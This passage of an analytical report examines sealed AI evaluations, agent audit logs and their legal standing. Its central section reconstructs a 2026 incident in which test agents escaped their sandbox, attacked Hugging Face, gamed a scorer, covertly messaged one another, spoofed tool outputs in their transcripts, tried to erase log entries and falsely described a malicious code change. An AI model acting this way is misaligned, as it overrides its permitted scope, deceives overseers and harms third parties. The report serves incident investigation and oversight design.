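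Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in the labels. For three of the sources, language models flagged unnecessary permissions, and a permission counted only when two models agreed. If either of those models is then evaluated against the labels, it can't miss anything, because the labels include only permissions it had already flagged. They therefore used a different model as the judge for their comparison. It scored 0.695, and the scanner scored 0.648 on the same configurations.

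The rerun reproduced the published output byte for byte, but the overall score was just as misleading the second time. Publishing the result for each source separately, beside the score of a trivial method, would have exposed these problems to any reader. A signature can cover a table of six results as easily as a single number, but someone has to choose to report the table before the enclave produces its one result.

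### Conditions unlike the agent's work

Results can change a good deal depending on how the questions are presented. The 4-bit Llama model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly. Excluding replies that the test code couldn't read as an answer raises this to 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues also quote 66.7% for a full-precision Llama model that was first given five worked examples. None of these scores is wrong, but they describe different conditions.

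Those questions were all of one type, but an agent's work may differ much more from the test. The prototype gave its model a short system prompt, no tools and a limit of 256 tokens per reply on the toxicity test, and it skipped prompts too long for the model's settings. The invoice agent reads long documents and can send money. A model that declines a toxic request in a chat could still pay a forged invoice.

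CatchBench shows how poorly results can transfer from one set of runs to another. One of its tasks is to predict from the early steps of a run whether the agent will fail, with a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method reached 0.818 on runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs. On tau-bench, in which agents deal with customers, no method scored above 0.645. Anyone who had seen only the SWE-Gym result would have expected much better performance on tau-bench. More generally, benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", according to a NIST draft on evaluation that Zhao quotes.

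If the signed result includes hashes of the system prompt, tool list and settings, an auditor can compare them with those of the deployed agent to detect differences from the tested one. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the check at the time of use compares the weights, so it would still succeed if the operator had added a payment tool since the test.

### Publishing only the good runs

A developer who can't falsify a result can still run the test several times and publish the best one. In tests of the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on the same kinds of test in three set-ups, and its general-knowledge scores were 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6%. They attribute the differences mostly to chance in how the model picks its words. Toxicity rates ranged from 1.7 to 2.4%. A developer could publish only the best figures, 52.6% and 1.7%, and both would be genuine results.

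Selective publication can have a much larger effect when the evaluation has a pass mark. In the invented example, an unsafe model has a 40% chance of passing. If runs were independent, a developer who ran the test three times and published any pass would have a pass to publish for 78% of unsafe models (1 − 0.6³) and almost all safe ones. Of the models with a published pass, 16.4% would then be unsafe, so selection alone would cancel everything the seal achieved. Repeated runs on the same questions usually give more similar results than independent runs would, so the real effect would be smaller, but a developer can also vary the model slightly between runs.

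Selective reporting is the one weakness that cryptography can largely expose. Before a run, the developer and the auditor register the hashes of the model and test, the number of runs and the pass mark in a public log. Afterwards, anyone can see which registered runs have no result. Someone has to enforce registration, and in Attestable Audits the auditor is well placed to do so. Every new enclave needs its own encrypted copy of the test, so the auditor knows how many runs have begun and could refuse to send the test for an unregistered one. Without registration, whoever runs the machine could hide a bad result by preventing the enclave from publishing it. Schnabl and colleagues leave attacks that block communication out of their threat model.

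Registration doesn't cover tests the developer runs beforehand. If the test is public, the developer can try 20 versions of a model on its own computers and register only the one that passes. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, although the developer can still try out versions on similar questions.

Researchers can have the same problem without dishonesty when they look at the data before deciding which comparison to report. CatchBench compares its early-warning methods with a fixed score of 0.70 on both sets of runs. Zhao and colleagues state that they fixed the tau-bench comparisons before scoring but put together the SWE-Gym comparisons after seeing the scores, and they treat only the SWE-Gym ones as exploratory. Readers have to take their word for the order, which a timestamped hash of the plan would have let anyone check.

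### What a seal adds to a weak test

Defenders of sealed evaluations can fairly argue that even a weak test is better with a seal, because the developer can't later claim that the score belonged to another model, and the auditor can't deny which questions it asked. Other people can also repeat the test and may find what is wrong with it. Schnabl and colleagues add that a user who gets a harmful reply from a tested model can show the signed reply to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Without the attestation, the developer could claim that the reply came from a different model or that the user had invented it.

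The coding tests partly support this. OpenAI and an outsider both found faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its tasks, and Zhao could make the comparison by source because CatchBench publishes its data and predictions. But neither benchmark needed an enclave for this, because the checks relied mostly on public questions and code. A seal would mainly have tied the scores to particular models and versions.

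The same benefits are weaker when the test is secret, the case Attestable Audits is designed for. The public then sees only a hash of the questions and a score. If a third of the questions are faulty, only the auditor and the regulator can discover it, and the auditor may be reluctant to check.

The auditor could partly solve this by arranging the questions in a Merkle tree, publishing the root with the result, and disclosing a few questions that someone else chose at random, each with a proof that it belonged to the test. If 30% of the questions were faulty, the chance that ten random ones were all sound would be below 3%. The auditor would have to replace the disclosed questions before the next test, but most would remain secret. Alternatively, the auditor could publish the whole test once it is no longer in use, and the hash would prove that these were the original questions.

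### Whether a seal earns a weak test too much trust

People who see a valid signature and an enclave may think better of the test than it deserves. Some of the wording used for sealed results could encourage this. Schnabl and colleagues write that their method lets users verify that they are dealing with a "compliant AI model", although users can verify only a score. Jin and colleagues worried that people would misread their guardrail proofs in the same way. Liang and colleagues are more careful and state that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

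Neither Schnabl and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested whether a seal changes how much people trust a result, so for now the worry about readers is only an argument, and it could be wrong. A buyer who has to look up the test behind a hash may ask more questions about that test than one who gets a score in a brochure.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether a seal makes people trust a weak result more. Researchers could show two groups of procurement staff the same weak result, one with a seal and one without, and ask how likely the agent is to pay a forged invoice. A third group could see the sealed result together with the share of unsafe models that the test is known to miss. If the seal raised confidence and disclosing that share lowered it again, auditors would have a good reason to publish the share next to every signature.

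## What could records establish after the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

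Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each tried to reconstruct what the agents had done. Neither OpenAI nor the outside team mentions a hash chain or a witness for any of the logs, so every judgement below about what a seal would have changed is counterfactual.

### Who wrote the records

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the intrusion through its own security logs. Software that uses language models to sort alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. OpenAI had transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning, as well as alerts from its monitoring tools.

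The agents also created a record by writing messages to one another. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but they shared Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages, and wrote the messages in its folder names.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three received during six days on OpenAI's premises and what was missing from it.

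| Record | Who wrote it | Gaps and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI's test system | No times for single actions, some activity lost, some false tool outputs |
| Message board | The agents, on OpenAI's server | Messages sent by other routes, and everything before 6 July |
| Logs on a code sandbox the agents used | The agents' software | Actions that Hugging Face could not recover |

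The board's messages begin on 8 July because OpenAI had replaced the server two days earlier, after a previous break-in by agents, and the replacement erased the earlier messages. OpenAI says it kept the old server's storage, but the outside team saw no board activity from before the replacement.

OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July. By then agents had gained administrator rights on the server and could have changed old messages. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful one, and they think it unlikely that agents altered the copy much. If a hash of the board had been stored elsewhere every hour, they could have checked the copy against it. This is one of the few places where a seal would clearly have helped, by making the investigators more certain, although it would not have stopped the attack.

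The agents had trouble with provenance themselves, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began signing their messages. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Where the figures come from

Four figures from the incident have circulated widely, and each counts something narrower than it seems to.

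| Figure | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 actions | Logs on the code sandbox | Actions that Hugging Face recovered |
| About 1,200 agents | A text search of OpenAI's transcripts | Runs whose transcript contains the board's address |
| About 700 attackers | GPT-5.6 Sol reading the transcripts | Runs that attacked Hugging Face or prepared to, for instance by looking for leaked credentials |
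| Over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's copy of the board | Messages, plus files reassembled from about a million fragments |

Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the first figure covers the actions "we were able to recover" between 9 and 13 July. The figure is easy to misquote as the number of actions logged, or even taken, but the wording implies that some were lost, without showing how many. The period also starts two days before the agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server, so part of the total may be preparation. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had earlier reported "tens of thousands of automated actions", also from Hugging Face. The true number may be that high, but the recovered log doesn't establish it.

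The message count depends on the method. Wijk and colleagues give about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Their breakdown by type adds up to 70,288 messages for the week, not counting files. The smaller figure apparently leaves out automated logs and coordination messages. When they counted from the transcripts instead of the board, they got about 110,000, which they consider too high because it includes duplicates and messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

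### Testing the transcripts against the board

At first the outside team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much these covered, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the run that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages concerning the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the original transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set.

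In the larger set, the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action behind them and six more to a likely author, but could not explain the last one. Many transcripts break off early or lost a stretch when the agent's container (its walled-off workspace) reset, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This is how accountants test whether books are complete, with the transcripts as the books and the board as the outside evidence. Valid seals on the first 285 transcripts would not have revealed that most of the activity was missing, but a list of every run, filed with a witness as each one began, probably would have. The test is less reassuring to someone who distrusts OpenAI, because OpenAI held both records. Hugging Face's account, which OpenAI did not control, matches the transcripts on at least one point. The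 transcripts show agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reports shutting them out.

The transcripts lacked a time for each action, and OpenAI told the team that it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. The team searched the transcripts for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. When the team hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Recording a time in every entry would have made this work unnecessary, whether or not the records were sealed.

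### Nine days to find the source

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and the attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

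In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI explains how it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on an outside service. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange about the credentials as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The companies established OpenAI's responsibility only by matching their logs.

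OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July with an alert about agents attacking its own systems, not Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face following up the server's name.

OpenAI had also received earlier signals that its agents were getting out:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
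| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An unauthorised user and signs of an administrator-level break-in on Artifactory, after an outage | Took the server offline, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

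Missing records therefore explain little of the delay. Monitoring tools raised alerts and people investigated them, but the investigators didn't understand what they had found or didn't pass it on. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the board or what the agents' communication meant, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A seal would have preserved those warnings but almost certainly wouldn't have changed the outcome.

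Monitoring the agents' reasoning as they wrote it might have made a difference. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed, in which models read other models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly for days. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for, and the outside team didn't check the claim.

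Someone still has to decide to stop the activity after an alert, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may be a more important change. Under it, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### False entries in genuine transcripts

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flags without exploiting the flaw. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, although OpenAI ran no such check. They set out to deceive the scorer, and some managed to put false entries into their transcripts.

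The agents did this by interfering with the software that carried out their tool calls. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST", because the system had run a different, hidden command. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious trials, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. Their automated search missed some false outputs that they found by other means.

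In its own report, by contrast, OpenAI acknowledges the attempts but states that none of those it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, which matches what the outside team found, or its graders and monitors may use a different log. The two reports came out on the same day, the outside team had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, and neither report explains the difference.

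A hash chain would not have caught the false outputs, just as it would not have caught the record that Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify. Catching them would have required a second recorder, out of the agents' reach, to log which command actually ran. The agents that did this had already broken out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, so they might have been able to interfere with a recorder there too. The transcript was the best evidence because an agent had to prepare the deception through ordinary tool calls, which stayed visible.

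Some agents also aimed to delete earlier entries that showed them obtaining a flag illegitimately. They often edited the log files they could find in their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's system recorded separately. The agents' lack of access protected the transcripts, as one might have expected a seal to do. A seal on the local files would have exposed the edits only if the files' hashes had been sent off the machine beforehand.

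Agents also misdescribed their actions to people. One used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository. It labelled the change "isolated diagnostics" and asked that nobody merge it, although Wijk and colleagues describe the change as malicious. The repository accurately recorded the false description, and a signature would have confirmed only who submitted it. Comparing the description with the code exposed the falsehood, but the model that first summarised the episode for the investigators failed to make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

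### What the agents' reasoning adds

Hugging Face inferred from a log of actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the agents wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

The team had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' saved runs. It chose the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or saved runs for about 30%. The team had no time to check these labels in detail. The categories also overlap, because a saved run could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had evaluated it.

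Other evidence supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the labels. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says a universal cheat was found within four hours. An agent that can already compute its flag has little use for a stolen one. OpenAI also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved, so many of them may have had no solution to steal. OpenAI nonetheless describes the agents in its report as looking for solutions. It is well established that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but their exact aim in attacking Hugging Face is less certain.

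The reasoning is more valuable as evidence of what the agents knew. An action log can't show whether an agent mistook Hugging Face for part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The team found many similar remarks and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

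There are reasons to take such passages fairly seriously. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a search for attempts to doctor the reasoning found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would read only their actions. OpenAI also tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, which gives the models less incentive to make it look acceptable. Still, a written reason doesn't prove what caused an action, and the passages are often so terse that the investigators weren't sure what they meant.

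Conclusions about what the agents did not think are weaker. The team's search found little reasoning about hiding from people, and only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did so. GPT-5.6 Sol did this reading too. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, it made errors the team didn't notice for some time, and it was one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that their analysis tool deceived them. A plain statement of intent that a person has read is much better evidence than a model's report that it found none.

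Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI allowed the team to publish thirty passages of reasoning word for word, and the rest are paraphrased or left out. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI chose the period covered, which excluded both the earlier incidents in training and the attack on its own systems after 13 July, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The team says that, except where noted, these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. The team also couldn't run experiments on the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access.

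A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

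A seal could matter a good deal to a later investigator. OpenAI assured the team that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction but could not independently confirm OpenAI's assurance. If OpenAI's system had sent a hash of each transcript to a witness as the run ended, OpenAI could still have kept the text secret, and anyone who later gained access to it could have checked that the reasoning had not changed since the day of the attack.

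## What do laws, standards and courts ask of these records?

OpenAI decided which records of the July attack the outside investigators could see. For some AI systems, EU law will soon leave companies less choice by requiring them to log events and keep the logs.

### The EU AI Act's duties

The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include agents that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying invoices is not classified as high-risk, so the rules don't cover the invoice agent. If the same firm bought an agent that ranks job applicants, four articles would matter. This report calls the company that puts the system on the market the vendor and the firm that uses it the operator; the Act calls them the provider and the deployer.

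| Article | Duty | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Vendor |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Vendor |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Vendor |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Operator |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the vendor's monitoring after the sale, and support the operator's monitoring in use. As aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

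*Article 19*, as reproduced on activemind.legal, requires the vendor to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6), also on activemind.legal, sets the same limit for operators. If the vendor hosts the applicant agent and the firm sees only a web page with rankings, the firm may have no log to keep. If both hold logs, an investigator can compare them, but both logs may come from the same harness. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, since a dispute can easily start later.

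The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, and which input produced a match. They must also identify the people who verified the result, because Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

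For the applicant agent, Article 14 requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Operators must also provide competent oversight, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Neither duty explicitly requires a log entry for each approval. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12 because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is a reasonable reading of Article 12's purposes, but it goes further than the wording.

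None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the wording of the four articles unchanged. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit the logging duties for some regulated products if product law gives equivalent protection.

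### What the Act does not require

None of the four articles mentions hashes, signatures or tamper evidence, and none requires anyone to show that a log is complete. The vendor page *EU AI Act Article 12*, from TensorTrail, presents hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as its way of meeting that article. An operator may well want these features even though the article doesn't require them.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft makes the stronger claim that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but that paragraph contains no such rule. The draft also places the six-month minimum in Article 12 and applies the list for biometric systems to high-risk systems in general. It says the duties start in August 2026, although its latest version came out on 19 August, three weeks after the Omnibus had postponed them.

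A regulator could still reasonably argue for sealing under the Act. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that any engineer can edit unnoticed arguably doesn't provide it. No court can have tested this argument, because the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet.

The Omnibus deals with incomplete records only indirectly. It lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data. The office can also fine a company that answers a formal request with incomplete or misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms. An order to retain data can't recover an entry that the harness never wrote.

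### Standards in preparation

Technical standards may fill in some of what the Act leaves open. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once such a standard is final and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A logging standard that required tamper evidence could therefore make sealing common without any change to the Act.

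ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems. Companies can follow an ISO standard voluntarily, but the standard doesn't create that presumption on its own. In September 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging. None of the guidance Zhao examined specifies which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

Sharif's draft maps the Agent Audit Trail to both standards. However, Sharif describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338. Sharif also claims that hash chaining meets the integrity requirements of prEN 18229-1. Even if it meets the current requirements, they could change before the standard is final.

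Private requirements can take effect sooner. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance. It requires companies to log their agents' activity for use by auditors and incident investigators. AIUC-1 is not law, but a customer or insurer can already require it in a contract.

### Two drafts by individuals

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. The IETF's page for the March 2026 first version of the Agent Audit Trail lists it as an individual draft with no intended status, although Sharif wrote "Standards Track" at the top. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors replace them, and under their standard notice, people may cite them only as "work in progress". Even in AIMS, which a working group has adopted, a "MUST" creates no legal duty, as Zhao notes.

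*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes another format, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, which packs a session's log, a signature and a program for checking them into one file.

| | Agent Audit Trail, August version | AIVS, March version |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 12, including the agent's identity and version, the action, the outcome, and whether the entry came before or after the action | 11, including the tool, its inputs and outputs, any error, the cost and the time |
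| Arguments of a tool call | Hash only | Text, with passwords and similar values removed |
| What the hash of an entry covers | The whole entry | Row number, session, kind of action, tool, cost, time and the previous hash |
| Signature | Optional | Optional |
| What it claims to prove | That nobody has changed entries unnoticed, and that a policy was enforced before the action | That nobody has changed, inserted, deleted or reordered actions, and, with a signature, whose key signed the log |

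Neither draft requires the name of the model. It is optional in the Agent Audit Trail, and AIVS has no field for it.

AIVS has a serious gap, shown in the third row, because its hash doesn't cover a tool's inputs, which for the invoice agent include the amount. Somebody could change the 45 to 54, leave every hash alone and still pass the check. A signature wouldn't help, because it covers only a hash of the entries' hashes. Only changes to hashed fields are detectable, although Stone states that a change to any field is. An operator could close the gap by sending a witness the hash of the finished file, since that hash would cover the inputs too.

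The checking program comes from the party whose log it checks. A forger could supply one that always reports success, so the recipient should run a copy from another source. The public key comes in the same file, and Stone acknowledges that nobody else vouches for it. Stone also concedes that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. In the draft's summary, Stone still promises proof that "every action in an agent session is accounted for", but the chain stays intact when the harness fails to log an action.

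The Agent Audit Trail has the better chain. For high-risk systems, its August version also requires one entry before any action that moves money and another afterwards. Sharif argues that a denial logged only afterwards doesn't show that anything blocked the action. But the software that writes each entry also records its timing, so it could label a late entry as an early one. A timestamp from a timestamp authority on the first entry, earlier than the time on the bank's record, would make the order clear. The draft recommends such timestamps only at the two highest of its five trust levels.

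For the middle trust level and above, the draft recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log. Its examples are gateways, middleware and outside monitoring systems, but the operator can run the gateways and middleware itself.

### What a US court does with a sealed record

Suppose a dispute over the 60-euro payment reaches a US federal court. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers the log must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. One way is to describe the system that made it and show that the system produces accurate results. Since December 2017, two further rules have let a qualified person provide this kind of evidence in a written certificate, so that no witness need appear just to authenticate the record:

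- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the harness's log.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which examiners usually authenticate by comparing hashes.

A matching hash under Rule 902(14) usually covers a shorter period than a seal with a witness. An examiner who copies the firm's log in June can certify that the copy's hash matches the original's. If somebody changed an amount in April, the hashes still match because both logs contain the change, but the witness's note from March would expose it.

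Authentication also doesn't establish that the content is true. The official notes to these rules give the example of a spreadsheet. A certificate shows only that the spreadsheet came from the computer, and the other side may still argue that its information is unreliable. Similarly, a Vermont statute presumes that a properly verified blockchain record is authentic, but expressly does not extend that presumption to the truth of its contents.

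Human statements in a log may also face an objection under the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court if a party offers them to prove what they assert. Courts usually don't apply the rule to purely machine-generated data, because only a person can make a statement in the relevant sense. If the firm offered the office manager's note "checked with supplier" to prove that the check happened, it would probably need the exception for routine business records, and the other side could try to show that the log is untrustworthy. A customer could use the same note against the firm more easily, because an employee's statement about their own work generally isn't hearsay when an opponent offers it against the employer.

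A proposed Rule 707 would apply when someone offers machine output that amounts to expert opinion without calling an expert. They would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as a human expert's opinion must. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. It could matter for a guardrail's verdict that a message was safe, or for GPT-5.6 Sol's labels of the attacking agents' motives, but it would hardly affect an entry recording that a payment went out.

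### What EU law presumes about a timestamp

In the EU, national rules mostly determine how courts weigh evidence, but the eIDAS regulation gives some timestamps special weight. A court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp is "qualified", meaning that it comes from an officially approved provider and meets set technical requirements, the court must presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data haven't changed since, unless the other side proves otherwise. Many timestamping authorities use the RFC 3161 format, but that alone doesn't make a timestamp qualified, so an operator that expects disputes should check the provider's status.

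A 2024 amendment to eIDAS created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. Neither presumption covers whether the entries are true. If the harness logged "passed" for an account check that never ran, a qualified timestamp would be strong evidence that the false entry existed that morning.

### When somebody asks for erasure

If the 45-euro supplier is self-employed, the name and account number in entry 2 are personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand erasure of their data in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs it, but deleting the entry breaks the chain.

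The law resolves part of this conflict. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR lets a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. An operator of a high-risk system can therefore probably keep the entries it needs for those six months, but needs another reason to keep personal data longer. The invoice agent's firm usually has one, because tax and accounting rules require it to keep payment records for years. Keeping the chain intact is unlikely to be a sufficient reason by itself, since the firm could have designed the log differently.

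The usual design stores personal data outside the chain and puts only a hash of it in the chain. When the data must be deleted, the firm erases it and leaves the hash, so every link remains valid. The Agent Audit Trail does this for inputs and outputs.

When an entry must be deleted entirely, the draft replaces it with a tombstone, an entry stating that a deletion took place. In the toy log, the tombstone for the 45-euro payment would carry the old hash, 74, so that a verifier could continue to entry 3. But the verifier would have to accept 74 without any content to check it against. An operator could remove an embarrassing payment and label the deletion a privacy request. The operator could also change the date or kind of action given in the tombstone, because the old hash doesn't cover the new text. An auditor would need to compare the tombstones with the privacy requests people actually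 made.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Although nobody can calculate the original data from a SHA-256 hash, anyone who has the hash can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the two. An amount up to 1,000 euros has only 100,000 possible values in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second. If the hash also covers the payee and the guesser has a list of the firm's 200 suppliers, there are 20 million combinations, which still take only seconds to hash.

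Sharif writes that the hash of an entry's full content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". In practice this is true of long, unpredictable text such as a model's reasoning, but not of a payee and an amount, and the draft requires a plain hash of a tool call's arguments. The draft also recommends keeping the content hash in the tombstone if the original entry had one. If the content was short, somebody who suspects what the erased entry contained could use the hash to confirm it.

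A hash can therefore still be personal data, and under the draft, companies should look for personal data "even in hashed form". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder can identify the person. By that reasoning, the hash might be personal data for the firm, which can match it to a supplier, but not for a witness who cannot.

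The technical remedy is a salt, a long random value that the harness adds to the data before hashing. The harness stores the salt with the data, gives it to an auditor who needs to check the entry, and deletes it along with the data. With a salt of 128 random bits, a guesser would have to try about 2¹²⁸ values for each possible amount. The protection depends on deleting every copy of the salt.

### Deleting the content or the key

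Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, shows how erasure can work in a running system. It encrypts messages, tool arguments and results in its database. The chain covers a hash of the content and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted text, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction in an added chain entry. This is better than a tombstone because the chain also covers the notice of erasure, and the original row keeps its place.

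Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure. The term normally means destroying the decryption key, but the paper describes clearing the encrypted data instead. One master key protects all the content, so destroying it would erase everyone's data. But while the key exists, anyone who holds it can read the supplier's details in any old backup that still contains them.

If each person's data had a separate key, the firm could destroy one key and make every copy of that person's data unreadable, including copies in backups. This works only if the backups don't contain the key and nobody can derive it again. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the key for any event can be derived from the batch key, so to erase a single payment the firm would have to re-encrypt any other events it wanted to keep and then destroy the batch key.

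Some information about a person can remain in the permanent part of the log. A short message can be guessed from its hash as easily as an amount can, unless the software adds a salt. aiAuthZ also records a reason for each denial, and in one of the paper's examples the reason contains the path of the requested file. If a file's name included the supplier's name, the supplier's name would remain in the log after the erasure.

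AIVS doesn't hash the inputs, so a firm can erase or replace them without breaking the chain. In aiAuthZ, the chain contains a hash of the content, so a firm can erase the content but can't replace it unnoticed, because the replacement wouldn't match the hash.

Erasure still leaves the auditor with less evidence. Once the content of the 60-euro entry is gone, the chain can show that the gateway allowed a payment but not who received it, so the auditor would have to ask the bank. The person requesting erasure may even be the fraudster who received the money. The firm should check for open disputes before it deletes anything, because the GDPR's exception for legal claims is no use once the data are gone.
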